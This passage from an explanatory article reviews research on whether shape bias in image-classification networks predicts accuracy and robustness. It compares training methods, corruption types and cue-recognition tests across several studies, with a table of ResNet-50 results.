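However, edge maps are an extreme way to teach shape. A network that learns from thin contours may fail when noise or blur damages them, and one that learns the overall form of objects might do better. The experiment shows that a stronger shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, but some ways of using shape could still help.

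A further test suggests that networks trained on ordinary photographs already have features that survive blur and features that respond to shape, but give them little weight. Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of such a network and used blurred pictures to retrain only the numbers that scale and shift each filter's output. Accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. When they did the same with stylized pictures, shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. Training on the same corruption used in the test doesn't measure robustness, but the frozen filters can't have learned anything new, so the network must already have had these features.

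### One architecture, 48 kinds of training

Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether shape bias predicts performance more generally by comparing 48 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet without extra photographs but with different methods. The stronger a network's shape bias, the less accurate it tended to be on ordinary photographs. The table shows six of the networks, with all figures in percent. DeepAugment and AugMix are augmentation methods.

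| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern training recipe | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 |
| Noise | 51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 20.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 |
| Moderate adversarial | 54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 23.1 |
| Strong adversarial | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 |

Three of these networks have a shape bias between 51% and 54%, yet their accuracy on corrupted photographs ranges from 37.5% to 59.5%. The network with the modern recipe has an even stronger texture bias than the ordinary one, but does better on all three tests.

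Adversarially trained networks performed best on sketches, cartoons and similar pictures when their shape bias was about 50%, and worse when it was higher or lower. Among the other networks, a higher shape bias went with moderately better performance on such pictures, but Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant relationship between shape bias and resistance to image corruption.

Shape bias plausibly matters most for sketches and paintings, because the objects in them lack their usual texture. When Hermann and colleagues combined augmentations to raise shape bias, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on sketches and from 7.7% to 14.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, but fell on ordinary photographs.

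Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested 39 augmentations one at a time on 100 ImageNet classes. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on pictures in unusual styles but worse on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. The link between shape bias and the style results is partly circular, because one of the five style tests consists of the same cue-conflict images that they used to calculate shape bias. Some augmentations improved both accuracy and robustness without targeting texture. For example, shifting the training pictures sideways raised accuracy on clean photographs from 89.1% to 92.2% and average accuracy on the altered ones from 38.9% to 42.8%. Golpayegani and colleagues attribute this to the fact that objects in ImageNet pictures tend to be centered.

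### When texture is the safer cue

The best cue depends partly on the object. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, selected 64 kinds of animals and 64 kinds of man-made objects from ImageNet. They trained some networks on versions of the photographs that kept mainly contours, and others on versions cut into shuffled tiles, which kept the texture. The shape networks were more accurate on man-made objects (71% against 62%), while the texture networks were more accurate on animals (74% against 69%). Corrupting the pictures lowered all the scores but didn't change which cue was better for each group.

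Which bias helps more also depends on the type of corruption. Qiu and colleagues trained two more networks on photographs of all 128 classes. They replaced about half the photographs with contour versions to train a shape-biased network, and with shuffled versions to train a texture-biased one. Across 15 types of corruption, the shape-biased network averaged 45.6% accuracy and the texture-biased one 41.3%. But the texture-biased network did better on all four types of blur and on pictures with a wavy distortion. Its lead was 6.6 points for zoom blur and only 0.3 for blur from an unfocused lens.

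Qiu and colleagues attribute this to blurring and warping, which they say change shape more than texture. That is surprising for blur, because blurring pictures raises shape bias. The contour pictures may instead have taught the network to depend on sharp lines, as Geirhos and colleagues suspected of their stylized network. The shuffled tiles also contain some local shape, so the second network didn't have to rely on texture alone.

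If the best cue varies from picture to picture, a network should do better when it can weight the cues differently for each one. Qiu and colleagues built a network with three sets of final layers, specialized in shape, texture and a mixture of the two, plus a component that weighted their answers for each picture. Its error score on ImageNet-C was 57.4, compared with 60.7 for a version whose three sets were all trained on the mixture. The weighting component gave the texture layers the most weight for blurred pictures.

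### Why the correlation changes sign

Shape bias and accuracy can rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on which networks researchers compare. Across the 16 architectures that Hermann and colleagues trained with identical settings, shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.66). But among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the texture-biased networks tended to be more accurate. Kim and colleagues found both patterns when they repeated the two comparisons with cue-conflict images.

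This is probably because the score rises for different reasons in the two cases. Suppose an ordinary network gives 15 shape answers and 50 texture answers on 100 conflict images, for a shape bias of 23%. A better architecture might recognize more shapes and just as many textures, say 20 and 50, which gives 29%. It has improved on one cue without getting worse on the other, so it should also be more accurate on photographs. Training the original architecture on pictures with distorted textures might instead give 20 shape answers and 30 texture answers. The shape bias is then 40%, but the network has lost much of a cue that is useful on ordinary photographs, so its accuracy may fall.

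The separate counts of shape and texture answers fit this explanation. Across the 16 architectures, the share of shape answers rose with accuracy (r = 0.73), while the share of texture answers was not significantly correlated with it (r = −0.37). When Hermann and colleagues added augmentations to a single architecture, texture answers fell by more than half.

Kim and colleagues' REFINED-BIAS test, which measures recognition of each cue separately, gives a more consistent result. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate networks tended to recognize both shapes and textures better. Kim and colleagues report the same for two families of large transformers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Shape preference, as their test defines it, also rose with accuracy whether they varied the training or the architecture.

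They call shape preference the more important contributor to performance, but their results are correlations. A network that recognizes objects better in general will probably do better on photographs, contours and texture patches, without any of these abilities causing the others. Twelve of the 32 networks had adversarial training, which can lower accuracy and weaken recognition of both cues, so those twelve could account for much of the pattern.

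The most accurate of the stylized networks from 2019 roughly fits the pattern, since it recognizes shapes better than an ordinary ResNet-50 and textures almost as well. Its small gain in accuracy may have come from this combination or from the extra round of training.
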